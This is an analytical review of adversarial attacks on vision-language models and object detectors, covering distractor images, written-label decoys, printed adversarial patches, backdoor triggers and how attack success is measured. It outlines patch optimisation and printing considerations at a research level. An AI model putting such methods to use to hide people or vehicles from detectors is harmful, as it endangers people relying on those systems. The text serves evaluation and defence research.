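For all ten models, wrong answers mentioned the distractor more often than right answers did. This makes it more likely that the distractor contributed to the errors, but doesn't prove it, because an answer can mention an object only to rule it out. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's answers mentioned the distractor in 35% of the cases it got right, and its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

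The two measures can differ widely. Of GPT-5's answers, 11.3% were wrong and mentioned the distractor, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. It would probably have answered many of those questions wrongly without the distractor, so blaming the distractor for all of these errors would overstate the harm. Researchers can avoid this by looking only at questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

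OpenVLThinker and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking are reasoning versions of the models listed above them. Both lost more accuracy than their counterparts, as did the other four reasoning versions in the study. When Sun and colleagues degraded the same 506 images with effects such as noise and blur, the reasoning versions kept slightly more of their accuracy on average than their counterparts, so the weakness did not extend to difficult images in general.

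The newer Qwen generation lost less accuracy than the older one, and GPT-5 lost less than GPT-4o. Models released since GPT-5 may therefore lose even less.

### Choosing the right image and still getting it wrong

A model may answer wrongly because it looked at the wrong thing, or because it found the right thing and misjudged it. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks. Each question needed only one image, and they added as many as five irrelevant ones. The distractors were whole images, not objects in the same scene.

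With five distractor images, Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy fell from 80.5% to 67.4%, a loss of 13.1 points. The researchers then told the model which image to use but left the others in place. Accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, to 69.7%. They also asked the model separately to select the relevant image:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, relevant image only (%) | With five distractors (%) | With the right image named (%) | Right image selected (%) |
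|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 87.7 | 67.7 | 79.3 | 99.4 |
| What'sUp | 97.1 | 74.1 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| CV-Bench | 78.3 | 66.9 | 63.4 | 88.0 |
| MIMIC | 74.6 | 69.3 | 65.8 | 99.1 |
| BLINK | 64.8 | 58.8 | 54.5 | 81.7 |

On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, the model selected the right image almost every time, but its accuracy still fell by 20 points. Looking at the wrong image is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, though someone who saw only the accuracy score could easily have assumed that it did.

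The average gain of 2.3 points from naming the right image is less informative. Naming the image recovered about half of the loss on CLEVR and What'sUp but lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks. Correct information should not make the task harder, but the instruction that named the image also changed how the model had to format its answer, which may have reduced accuracy. The true benefit could therefore be larger than 2.3 points. Asking questions about a single image in both formats would measure the effect of this change.

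Other tests also suggest that picking the wrong image is only part of the problem. When Huynh and colleagues let Qwen2.5-VL select an image and then removed the rest, accuracy rose to 76.7%, even though the model had sometimes selected the wrong one. Using five black images as distractors lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, so most of the harm came from the distractors' content rather than the length of the input.

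In nine of the model's 28 layers, they also blocked the connections that carry information from the distractor images to the text of the question. This corrected 47% of the answers that the distractors had made wrong and introduced errors in 5% of those that had stayed correct. Blocking each image's access to earlier images and text, in the same nine layers, corrected only 10% of the wrong answers and introduced errors in 57% of the correct ones. Information from the distractor images had apparently mixed into the model's representation of the question.

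Training can reduce this interference. Huynh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on other questions with distractor images and rewarded it for giving similar answers with and without them. When the model had to answer correctly in every ordering of the options, its accuracy with five distractors rose from 51.4% to 67.0%. Training on the same data without the reward for similar answers raised accuracy to 64.1%, so most of the gain came from practice with distractors. Unlike the training with flankers in the crowding experiments, this practice carried over to benchmarks the model had not trained on.

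Asking a model to select the relevant image does not always show which image it uses to answer. With five distractors, another VLM, LLaVA-OneVision, selected the right image for only 34.3% of the What'sUp questions but answered 61.8% of them correctly. If it had used the right image only 34.3% of the time and otherwise guessed among four options, its accuracy would have been about 49%. In a separate analysis with three distractors, it selected the second image far too often, regardless of which image was relevant. Its selections partly reflected this position bias, so they understated how often it used the right image.

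### Written labels as decoys

A written word can also act as a decoy. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues at OpenAI stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on an apple, and the image classifier CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. CLIP had learned to match images with text, so a written name could influence its output in much the same way as a picture of the object. The label would not fool a person. Anyone can make one with a pen, without access to the model or the optimisation used to create an adversarial patch.

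In part of their 2025 test, Bae and colleagues wrote the names of wrong categories on photographs, so that an image of a dog might carry the word "fish". This affected Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking less than handwritten formulas did in the mathematics problems. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models can resist a label like the one on the apple, because a word overlaid on a photograph may mislead a model less than a physical label on the object would.

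A drop in accuracy also can't show whether the word worked as a decoy. The word "fish" might lead the model to answer "fish", or it might cover useful detail and lead to any wrong answer. We can tell these apart because each photograph has eight versions, one for each wrong category. If the words only added clutter, about one in eight wrong answers would match the word on the image. A much higher share would mean that the model was reading the label and reporting it as the object.

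## Adversarial inputs and how the success of an attack is counted

An adversarial input, unlike the handwritten label on the apple, is found by optimisation, a search for the change to an image that does the most harm to a particular model. Researchers usually report the harm as a fall in AP or as an attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the model fails in the way the attacker wanted. Either number can be large when the attack itself had little effect, and AP may barely fall even when an attack has made a detector useless.

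### The search for a harmful change

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, give the general form of the search. If *x* is the original image, *δ* the change and *F* the model, the attacker looks for the *δ* that maximises

*D*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*x* + *δ*)), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *D* measures how much the two outputs differ and *ε* limits the size of the change. Without a limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat.

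One kind of limit on attacks allows changes across the whole image but keeps them faint. In an example by Guo and colleagues, a classifier recognised a robin with 98% confidence, then gave a wrong answer after an attack changed each pixel by at most 4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. But the attacker needs access to the image file, because a camera will not reproduce such small changes reliably.

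An adversarial patch has a limit on its area instead. Inside that area the attacker can use any pattern, so the patch is usually conspicuous. Once printed and placed in a scene, it has to work in photographs the attacker has never seen. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, therefore look for the patch that maximises the average of

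*L*(*F*(*A*(*δ*, *x*, *t*)), *y*)

over many images *x* and many random transformations *t*, such as rotations and changes in brightness. *A* applies the patch to the image, and *L* is the detector's loss, which grows as its output departs from the correct labels *y*. For patches that they intend to print, researchers often add penalties for colours that a printer can't reproduce and for very fine detail.

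### Hiding, relabelling and creating objects

Attacks on detectors have three main goals:

- A hiding attack stops the detector from reporting a real target.
- A relabelling attack makes it report an object as something else.
- A creating attack makes it report an object that isn't there.

A hiding attack causes a missed target. A creating attack causes a wrong-target detection, and so does a relabelling attack that makes the system label a litter bin as a "pedestrian".

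The conditions for success differ between these goals. *DETOUR* (2026) defines them for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a trigger in the image later causes an error. Hiding a class of objects succeeds only if the detector finds none of them, while creating an object succeeds if at least one false box appears. In a photograph of ten pedestrians, hiding nine would count as a failure and adding one false pedestrian as a success. Success rates for the two goals are therefore not comparable.

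A relabelling attack can also be counted as a success when the detector still reports the correct label. *BadDet+* (2026) adds a true detection rate to check for this. An earlier backdoor attack, BadDet, had a success rate of 79.8% on one dataset, but the true detection rate was 81.2%. Since the two add up to 161%, the detector must have reported both the false label and the true one for at least 61% of the objects. A system that received both boxes would still have the correct detection, along with a conflicting one.

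Researchers who test patches on detectors have concentrated on hiding attacks, which *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes as among the most practical in the physical world. Most published success rates are therefore evidence about missed targets and only weak evidence about wrong-target detections.

### One attack, several scores

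Guo and colleagues list several scores for attacks on detectors, and some studies also use the fall in confidence. Each leaves something out:

| Score | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AP | Changes in the ranking and overlap of boxes | Whether targets fall below the threshold in use |
| Attack success rate | How often the intended error occurs | Other errors, and whether the attack caused the failure |
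| Fall in mean confidence | How much less confident the detector is about targets | How many targets it misses, and any false boxes |
| Missed-target rate | The share of targets with no matching box | What the detector reported instead |
| False positives per image | The number of boxes that match no target | What those boxes are on |

AP can stay high under a very effective attack. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a car detector on 780 images from a camera above a street. On test images without patches, the detector's AP was 1.00 and its average confidence for the cars was 0.96. Pasting a patch optimised against this detector onto the cars' roofs lowered the average confidence to 0.14 but AP only to 0.95, because the detector still gave the cars higher confidence than almost everything else in the images. At the usual confidence threshold of 0.5, it would have missed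 most of the cars.

AP can also exaggerate an attack's effect. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a patch reduced mAP almost to zero although the detector still put at least one box on part of every person. Suppose a pedestrian fills a box 120 pixels high, and a patch makes the detector box only the upper 55 pixels at the same width. The IoU is 0.46, so at a threshold of 0.5 the scoring program records a missed target and a false positive. The attack success rate uses the same matching rule, so the attack also counts as a success there, even though a car that received this box would probably still brake.

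Cao and colleagues propose a stricter rate, under which an attack hides a person only if no reported box overlaps the person's box. Their attack reached at most 52% by this measure on detectors it hadn't been optimised against. The rule suits a car that must stop for anything in its path, but it would be a poor test for decoys. If the detector misses a pedestrian but reports a mannequin whose box overlaps the pedestrian's by a single pixel, the attack counts as a failure. The rate also rises with the number of people in an image, because the attack succeeds if any one of them disappears. If a patch hides each person 20% of the time, independently, it succeeds on 20% of images with one person and 67% of images with five.

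Mean confidence is closer to what a hiding attack changes, but it can't replace a count of missed targets. If the mean falls from 0.9 to 0.6, every target may have a confidence of 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would keep them all. Or a third of the targets may have fallen to zero while the rest stayed at 0.9, and the same threshold would miss that third.

The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimised patches to hide cars from a detector that works on aerial images. They made some patches with simulated rain, fog and other weather and some without, then compared them in three placements and two kinds of test. The patches made without weather reduced confidence more in all six comparisons, and Woo and Lee conclude that simulated weather doesn't help the attacker. But the patches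 made with weather reduced mAP more in all six. Neither score measures how many cars fell below a given threshold, so the results don't show which patches would hide more cars from a working system.

### What the radar study's extra counts add

Zhang and colleagues attacked a detector that finds ships in synthetic aperture radar images, which a moving radar builds from echoes of its own signal. They report two counts in addition to mAP50 and mAP50–95, which is averaged over IoU thresholds. They compare their own patch, AAP, with three earlier methods.

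| Attack | Missed-target rate | False positives per image | mAP50 | mAP50–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.040 | 0.043 | 97.9 | 69.1 |
| DPatch | 0.065 | 0.052 | 90.4 | 65.8 |
| RobustDPatch | 0.087 | 0.143 | 92.2 | 67.5 |
| AdvPatch | 0.304 | 0.668 | 64.0 | 48.8 |
| AAP | 0.413 | 1.021 | 37.2 | 16.2 |

A coastguard who saw only mAP50 would learn that AAP did a lot of damage but not what kind. The counts show that the detector missed 41% of the ships, up from 4%, and raised about one false alarm per image, up from one in every 23. These problems call for different responses. A second sensor might find the missed ships, while the false alarms would send patrols to the wrong places.

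The two weakest attacks also change order when ranked by error counts instead of mAP50. DPatch lowered mAP50 more than RobustDPatch, but RobustDPatch caused more missed ships and nearly three times as many false alarms. Its extra false boxes probably ranked below most of the correct ones, so they would have had little effect on AP.

AAP reduced mAP50 by 62% but mAP50–95 by 77%, which suggests that many of the remaining boxes fitted the ships badly. Some of the false alarms may therefore lie partly on real ships and others on open water, and the count includes both without distinguishing them.

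The comparison also favours AAP because Zhang and colleagues used the ships' labelled positions to place and size it, but placed the earlier patches at random. They don't give the confidence threshold for the two counts. They say they selected 100 test images, but a single pass over 100 images can't produce an average of 1.021, so it is unclear how many images the counts cover.

### Failures that the pattern did not cause

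A patch can also cause a failure by covering part of the target, whatever the patch's pattern. Ships appear as bright spots in radar images, and AAP works by subtracting brightness from them. A uniform patch that darkened the ships by the same amount might have hidden some of them too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

Bayer and colleagues did run this kind of control. They placed plain grey patches on about half of the people in COCO's validation images, and sometimes elsewhere in the image, which lowered the AP of a standard YOLOv10 detector from 0.59 to 0.52. They then used 0.52 as the baseline for measuring the effect of each optimised patch. In their simplest experiment, the optimised patches lowered AP by a further 0.10 on average, so the plain patches account for about two fifths of the total fall.

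Woo and Lee used random patterns as their control. For patches on car roofs, the results were:

| Patch on the roof | mAP (%) | Average fall in confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | – |
| Random pattern | 20.0 | 29.1 |
| Optimised pattern | 6.0 | 72.6 |

They conclude that the optimised patterns, rather than simple covering, are the main cause of the drop in performance. The confidence figures support this, since a random pattern of the same size caused only 40% of the fall in confidence seen with the optimised patch. But the random pattern lowered mAP by 36 points, which is 72% of the optimised patch's 50-point drop. Anyone who compared the optimised patch only with clean images would attribute the whole 50-point drop to the attack.

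Distance, angle and blur also make detectors fail, even without an adversarial patch. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) corrects for this with a measure called attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it under the same viewing conditions. Suppose a detector misses a distant road sign in 50% of images when the sign is bare and in 70% when it carries a patch. The attack's raw success rate is 70%, but its attack gain is 20 percentage points.

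Attack gain is the increase in a detector's miss rate when a patch is added to a bare sign, so it includes the effect of covering part of the sign as well as the effect of the patch's pattern. If a detector missed the bare sign in 50% of images, the sign with a plain grey patch in 60%, and the sign with the adversarial patch in 70%, the attack gain would be 20 points, but only 10 of those would be due to the pattern. The miss rate on the bare sign also limits the gain. If the detector already misses the sign in 90% of images, a patch can add at most 10 points. A small gain at long range may therefore mean only that the detector was already missing most signs without the patch.

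### Success by distance and angle

A single success rate also depends on where the researcher stood with the camera. Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene instead measures success separately for each range of distances and angles:

1. It builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs taken from many positions.
2. An existing attack method optimises a patch for one view of the target.
3. The program attaches that patch to the target's surface in the model and leaves it unchanged.
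4. It renders the scene from other positions and records where the attack succeeds.

To check the renderings, Yuan and Zhang printed patches, stuck them on seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and photographed each object from about 300 positions on average. They compared the success rates in these photographs with AdvScene's and with those of a common shortcut, which warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it onto the image. These are some of the results:

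| Distance and angle from head-on | Printed patch (%) | AdvScene (%) | Pasted picture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
| All photographs | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

The pasted picture predicted success in 60% of cases up close and at steep angles, where the printed patch almost never worked. Its overall rate was only about six points too high, so someone who compared only the overall rates could have concluded that pasting was a reasonable substitute for printing.

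AdvScene's overall success rate is within one point of the printed result, which Yuan and Zhang report as 99.3% consistency. That figure overstates AdvScene's accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out. At 3 metres or more, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by about 15 to 17 points and was less accurate than the pasted picture. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the problem at long range and rely mainly on near and medium distances in their later tests. The check also used an image classifier, so it is only indirect evidence that the renderings are accurate for detectors.

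The later tests cover 59 scenes centred on single objects and 28 driving scenes from Waymo, with 2,457 rendered views of each scene. Success was generally highest near the view for which the attacker had optimised the patch, and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, where the targets were roadside signs, the attack gain fell faster and unevenly, because a car passes a sign on one side. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, were vulnerable from different camera positions. A patch that fools both detectors in one photograph could therefore hide a sign for much longer from a car using one detector than from a car using the other.

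Yuan and Zhang optimised some patches without simulating changes of view, and these had almost no effect away from the original position. Simulating geometric changes, such as rotation and perspective, helped far more than simulating blur or noise. A test that used patches made for one fixed view would therefore understate what a competent attacker could do.

### From pasted patches to printed ones

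Woo and Lee compared patches pasted into aerial images with printed ones photographed from above. The table shows how much of the detector's original confidence remained, with the printed results for two parked cars in sunlight:

| Position of the patch | Pasted | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 0.27 | 0.25 and 0.29 |
| On the ground around the car | 0.14 | 0.43 and 0.75 |

The patch around the car was more effective than the roof patch in the digital test but less effective in print. Woo and Lee suggest that it depends on precise alignment with the car and the road, which a program can guarantee but a person laying out strips of paper can't. A patch on the roof stays in place relative to the car. This explanation makes sense, and the reversal is a good reason not to judge which attack is most dangerous from digital results alone.

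The printed patches were probably not the ones in Woo and Lee's digital test, so some of the difference between the printed and digital results may come from the patches themselves. Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), for which Du, Chen and colleagues photographed patched cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone. The table also has no result for a printed random pattern, so it can't show how much of the fall came from covering the roof.

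The patch's effect also varied with conditions on the day. Du and colleagues photographed a car park from 60 metres. A patch on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence to 21% of its original value in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in sunlight. If a car started with a confidence of 0.95, the patch would reduce it to about 0.20 in shade and to 0.48 and 0.71 in sunlight. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss the car in shade and, narrowly, in one of the sunlit tests, but would detect it in the other.

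Printing doesn't always weaken a patch. Wang and colleagues pasted a roof patch into images of a street and also stuck a printed version on a real car there. The detector they had given extra training on that street had an average confidence of 0.36 with the pasted patch and 0.38 with the printed one. The detector without that training averaged 0.14 with the pasted patch and 0.01 with the printed one, so printing made the patch slightly more harmful.

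### How much the attacker should know

Many of these attacks assume that the attacker has complete access to the detector, including its internal parameters. Someone who wants to hide a car from a police drone is unlikely to have this access, so such tests may overstate the real risk. Patches are often less effective against detectors they weren't made for. When Wang and colleagues tried a patch made for YOLOv3 on YOLOv11n, a much smaller detector they had trained on the same street, YOLOv11n's average confidence fell only from 0.66 to 0.55.

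Du and colleagues defend giving the attacker full access to the detector as the worst case, which shows the most damage an attack could do. They say it can also be realistic, because some systems use openly available detectors and attackers can reverse-engineer others. An attacker may not need the exact model. In Wang and colleagues' street test, a pasted patch reduced average confidence from 0.96 to 0.36 even though it was made for the detector as it was before its extra training. However, the attacker in this test had the defender's training images, which a real attacker might lack.

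Weak attacks cause the opposite error, because a defence can look strong if nobody tries to get around it. Bayer and colleagues trained detectors to withstand particular patches, then optimised new patches against the improved detectors, and repeated this several times. All the trained detectors did better than the original against the first generation of patches, but they recovered only part of the lost AP against later ones. A test that stopped after the first generation would have made the training look much more successful than it was.

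ARMOR, Wang and colleagues' own defence, trains a detector on images with blacked-out backgrounds and random patches on the cars. Its measured strength also depended on the attack:

| Attack on the detector trained with ARMOR | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.92 |
| Patch made for the original detector | 0.73 |
| Patch made for the ARMOR detector | 0.62 |
| The most effective of five variations on that attack | 0.48 |

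The last attack started its search from a random pattern instead of the patch made for the original detector, but was otherwise the same as the one above it. That change lowered the average from above the usual threshold of 0.5 to just below it. ARMOR still did better than the other defences in the study, whose averages were between 0.14 and 0.30 against a patch made for the underlying detector. Even an attack with full access gives only an upper limit on a defence's robustness, because someone may find a better search.

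*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) also tests defences against attacks adapted to them. It compares defences by average precision and attack success rate because the accuracy with which they locate patches proved inadequate for this purpose.

An engineer choosing a detector needs results for attackers with and without access to the model. A patch made for a different model gives some idea of what an outsider could do now, and a patch made with full access shows what could happen if the model leaked or its maker published it. If the two results differ widely, the defence depends partly on keeping the model secret, and the engineer should plan for the model becoming public.

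## Where the box lands when an attack succeeds

When an attack hides a person from a detector, the detector may report nothing or draw its box somewhere else. An attack success rate counts both as the same failure. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) counted them separately for eleven models. The models that failed most often were mostly different from those that returned the most wrong boxes.

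### Eleven models and a grey patch

Six of the models are detectors. Three have a fixed list of classes, and three look for whatever a text prompt names. The other five models are VLMs with at most 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot or in a car. The researchers asked each VLM where the person was and read the box from its answer.

They trained a separate patch for each model on 1,324 photographs, each showing exactly one person, and tested it on another 331 from the same sources. The patch is a square at the centre of the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box, so the head and limbs stay visible. They trained each patch only to suppress the output that its model uses to report a person. For a detector, this output is its confidence or the match between an image region and the word "person". For a VLM, it is the probability of the token (a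 unit of text) that begins the box.

To exclude failures caused only by covering part of the person, Liang and colleagues first placed a plain grey patch of the same size on each person and kept only the images in which the model still found the person, with an IoU of at least 0.5. The conditional attack success rate (cASR) is the share of these images on which the model fails with the adversarial patch:

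cASR = failures with the adversarial patch among the images kept / number of images kept.

Suppose a model finds the person in 60 of 100 photographs with the grey patch. With the adversarial patch, it fails on 45 of those 60 and still fails on the other 40. The cASR is 45 / 60, or 75%. Subtracting the grey-patch failure rate from the adversarial-patch failure rate would give 85% − 40% = 45 points, which makes the attack look weaker because it includes the 40 photographs where the model had already failed.

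### Nothing, the patch or somewhere else

Liang and colleagues sort the failures into three kinds:

- Omission means that the model returns no valid box.
- Substitution means that it returns a box on the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5 between the two.
- Displacement means that it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

These results on the 331 test photographs are percentages of the images kept for each model. The three kinds add up to the cASR, apart from rounding.

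| Model | Type | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Fixed classes | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| YOLO26s | Fixed classes | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETRv2 | Fixed classes | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 |
| YOLO-World | Text prompt | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | Text prompt | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 |
| Grounding DINO-Base | Text prompt | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
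| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | VLM | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 |

YOLO11s is the most vulnerable model by cASR, failing almost four times as often as Qwen3-VL-2B. But YOLO11s usually returns nothing when it fails, and it draws a wrong box on only 5.5% of images. Qwen3-VL-2B draws a wrong box every time it fails, which is on 20.1% of images. Ranking these two models by wrong boxes would therefore reverse their order. Grounding DINO-Base returns the most wrong boxes, on 25% of images, although six other models have a higher cASR.

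A missing box reveals a failure only if the system already has information that a person is there. A robot following its owner can stop when the model returns no box, but a car would respond as if the road were empty. Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous because a system can detect a failure when it receives no box. For the car, though, YOLO11s's omissions could be just as hard to detect as Qwen3-VL-2B's wrong boxes, and the omissions are far more frequent.

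Some of the wrong boxes are also less serious errors than they seem, because the patch is on the person's body and a box around it still locates the right person. The main error is the box's size, which Liang and colleagues note would distort an estimate of distance. If the person is twice as tall as wide, the patch is a quarter of the person's height, and a system that judged distance from the height of the box would place the person at four times the true distance.

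Displacement covers an even wider range. The previous section's box over the upper 55 of a pedestrian's 120 pixels, with an IoU of 0.46, would count as displaced, and so would a box on a tree across the street. The count also depends on the required IoU. When Liang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, Qwen3-VL-2B's cASR rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, still with no omissions, while InternVL3-2B's rose only from 57.7% to 62.8%. Separately counting the boxes that don't touch the person would show how many of the displaced ones could send a robot to the wrong place.

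### Models that always write a box

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the form of each model's output. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin a box with a special token, and if the patch makes that token unlikely enough, the model outputs no box. More than 96% of the two models' failures are omissions. Detectors with a fixed list of classes behave similarly, because a patch that pushes the confidence below the threshold removes the box.

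The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and have no token that determines whether a box appears. A patch can make them write the wrong coordinates but can't easily make them write none. They also fail less often. Of the 331 test photographs, 41 come from a collection showing people in shirts printed with older adversarial patterns, which don't affect these models. On those 41, the new patches made InternVL3-2B fail on all the images kept and PaliGemma 2-3B on 97.6%, but none of the three text-writing models failed on more than 14.6%.

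The explanation is plausible, though five VLMs are too few to separate the effect of output format from that of their other differences. Results also vary with the prompt, so a result from one prompt can't be treated as a fixed property of the model. MiniCPM-V's original prompt told it to output only a box, and its omission rate was 0.7%. With three other prompts that lacked this instruction, the same patch caused omissions on 7.3% to 9.3% of images, and the cASR rose from 9.2% to between 19.7% and 42.7%. Rewording the prompt lowered LFM2.5-VL's cASR from 14.3% to 2.3% or less. Qwen3-VL-2B never omitted the box under any of its four prompts.

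The low cASR of the text-writing models may also be due more to the attack than to their robustness. The patches were designed to make a box less likely, which is a poor way to attack a model that writes one anyway. An attacker could instead choose where the box should go. *Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes such attacks, which alter the image digitally. In one version, the share of boxes that matched the attacker's target area rose from 0.13% to 61.84%. In a harder version, with smaller and more varied target areas, it rose from 8.89% to 30.14%.

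A model that always writes a box may write one even when the image contains no person. Liang and colleagues couldn't measure this because they used only images with one person.

### The same patches on street images

Liang and colleagues also tested the patches on 999 images from Waymo's cars, again with one person in each. None of the patches had been trained on such images.

| Model | cASR | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
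|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 86.1 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| YOLO26s | 38.7 | 31.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 18.7 |
| YOLO-World | 25.3 | 22.4 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Grounding DINO-Tiny | 62.1 | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 |
| Grounding DINO-Base | 40.2 | 1.4 | 18.0 | 20.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.3 |
| InternVL3-2B | 35.4 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 39.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 |
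| PaliGemma 2-3B | 15.4 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 5.8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 4.7 |

InternVL3-2B's displacement rose from 1.0% to 29.5%, and the share of its failures that produced a wrong box rose from about 2% to 87%. Its cASR fell from 57.7% to 35.4%, which on its own would suggest a weaker attack. Grounding DINO-Tiny's cASR barely changed, while its wrong boxes increased from 14.2% to 53.3% of images. However, LFM2.5-VL returned fewer wrong boxes than before, and the three detectors with fixed classes still failed mostly by omission.

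One possible reason is that the patches transferred only partly to the new images, so they could still move the box but no longer suppress it.

For InternVL3-2B, there is another possible reason. It found the person in only 27.6% of the Waymo images (about 276) without any patch, but in 305 images with the grey patch. Covering part of the person therefore helped it on at least 29 images, which suggests that its success on this set depends on small, harmless changes. This affects cASR because the measure counts failures among the images the model got right with the grey patch but ignores successes among those it got wrong.

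In an extreme case, a model might find the person in half of the images with a grey patch and in an unrelated half with a blue one. Half of the images kept after the grey test would then count as failures with the blue patch, giving a cASR of 50% without any attack. InternVL3-2B is probably far from this extreme, but testing a second plain patch would show how much of its 35.4% comes from the attack. The results for Grounding DINO are more convincing because both versions found about 90% of the people without a patch.

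### How TIDE would classify a box on the patch

TIDE, the toolbox by Bolya and colleagues that sorts errors by type, may not show the same pattern, because it compares boxes only with labelled objects and the patch isn't labelled. It would classify a box on the patch by its overlap with the person, which depends on the person's shape.

Suppose the box fits the patch exactly and the person's box has width *w*. The patch has sides of 0.5*w* and an area of 0.25*w*². Because it lies entirely inside the person's box, the IoU is the patch's area divided by the person's:

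- If the person is twice as tall as wide, the IoU is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125.
- If the person is three times as tall as wide, the IoU is 0.25 / 3 = 0.083.

TIDE separates localisation errors from background errors at an IoU of 0.1. It would therefore report a localisation error for the broader person and a background error for the slimmer one, although the patch fooled the model in the same way both times. The error type changes where a person's height is 2.5 times their width, so a person could change it by spreading their arms.

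The classification also changes how many errors TIDE reports. It reports one error if the box is classified as a localisation error, but two if the box is classified as a background error, because it then also counts the person as missed.

Liang and colleagues require the predicted box to have an IoU of only 0.5 with the patch, so the box can have anywhere from half to twice the patch's area. For a person twice as tall as wide, the box's IoU with the person can then range from 0.06 to 0.25 if it stays within the person's outline. Sorting failures only by their IoU with the person could therefore put two failures on the same person under different types, one with loose boxes on pedestrians and the other with boxes on bushes. Comparing each box with the patch as well avoids this, and is easy because the researchers know where they placed the patch.

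### What the eleven-model test leaves open

Liang and colleagues pasted their patches into the images and never printed or photographed one. Other researchers have shown that printed patches can hide people from a detector. Cao and colleagues attached a patch on a sheet of A4 paper to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from inside a car. The detector missed the pedestrian, but found the same person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that its printed patches worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and also hid people at angles of 30° to either side. These tests make it more likely that some of Liang and colleagues' patches would work when printed, but they focus on whether the person disappears, not on where else a box might land.

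The attacker in the eleven-model test also had full access to every model. Patches made without this access would probably cause fewer failures, and perhaps a different mix of them.

The comparison between detectors and VLMs depends on the confidence threshold chosen for the detectors. VLMs give no confidence score with their boxes, so the researchers accepted every VLM box. For detectors, they used a threshold of 0.5, or 0.3 for those with text prompts. At a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO-Base's cASR would have been 3.6%, lower than that of any VLM, and at 0.4 it would have been 77.4%. The lower threshold gives a better result partly because cASR doesn't penalise extra boxes. If a detector boxes both the person and the patch, the image counts as a success for the detector. The substitution rates therefore include boxes on a patch only when the person has no correct box.

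The study is a recent preprint, and nobody appears to have repeated it yet. It covers only patches designed to hide a person, so the wrong boxes it reports are side effects. An attacker who wanted wrong boxes could optimise for them directly.

### Patches made to attract a box

In *DPatch* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues placed a 20-by-20-pixel square in the corner of each photograph and trained it so that Faster R-CNN would report the square as a television and ignore everything else. In their four examples, the detector did so with a confidence of at least 0.997. This box is more clearly on the wrong target than a box on a person's chest, because the square lies away from the real objects. But *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that the method never restricted the pixels to valid colours, so nobody could have printed the patches faithfully.

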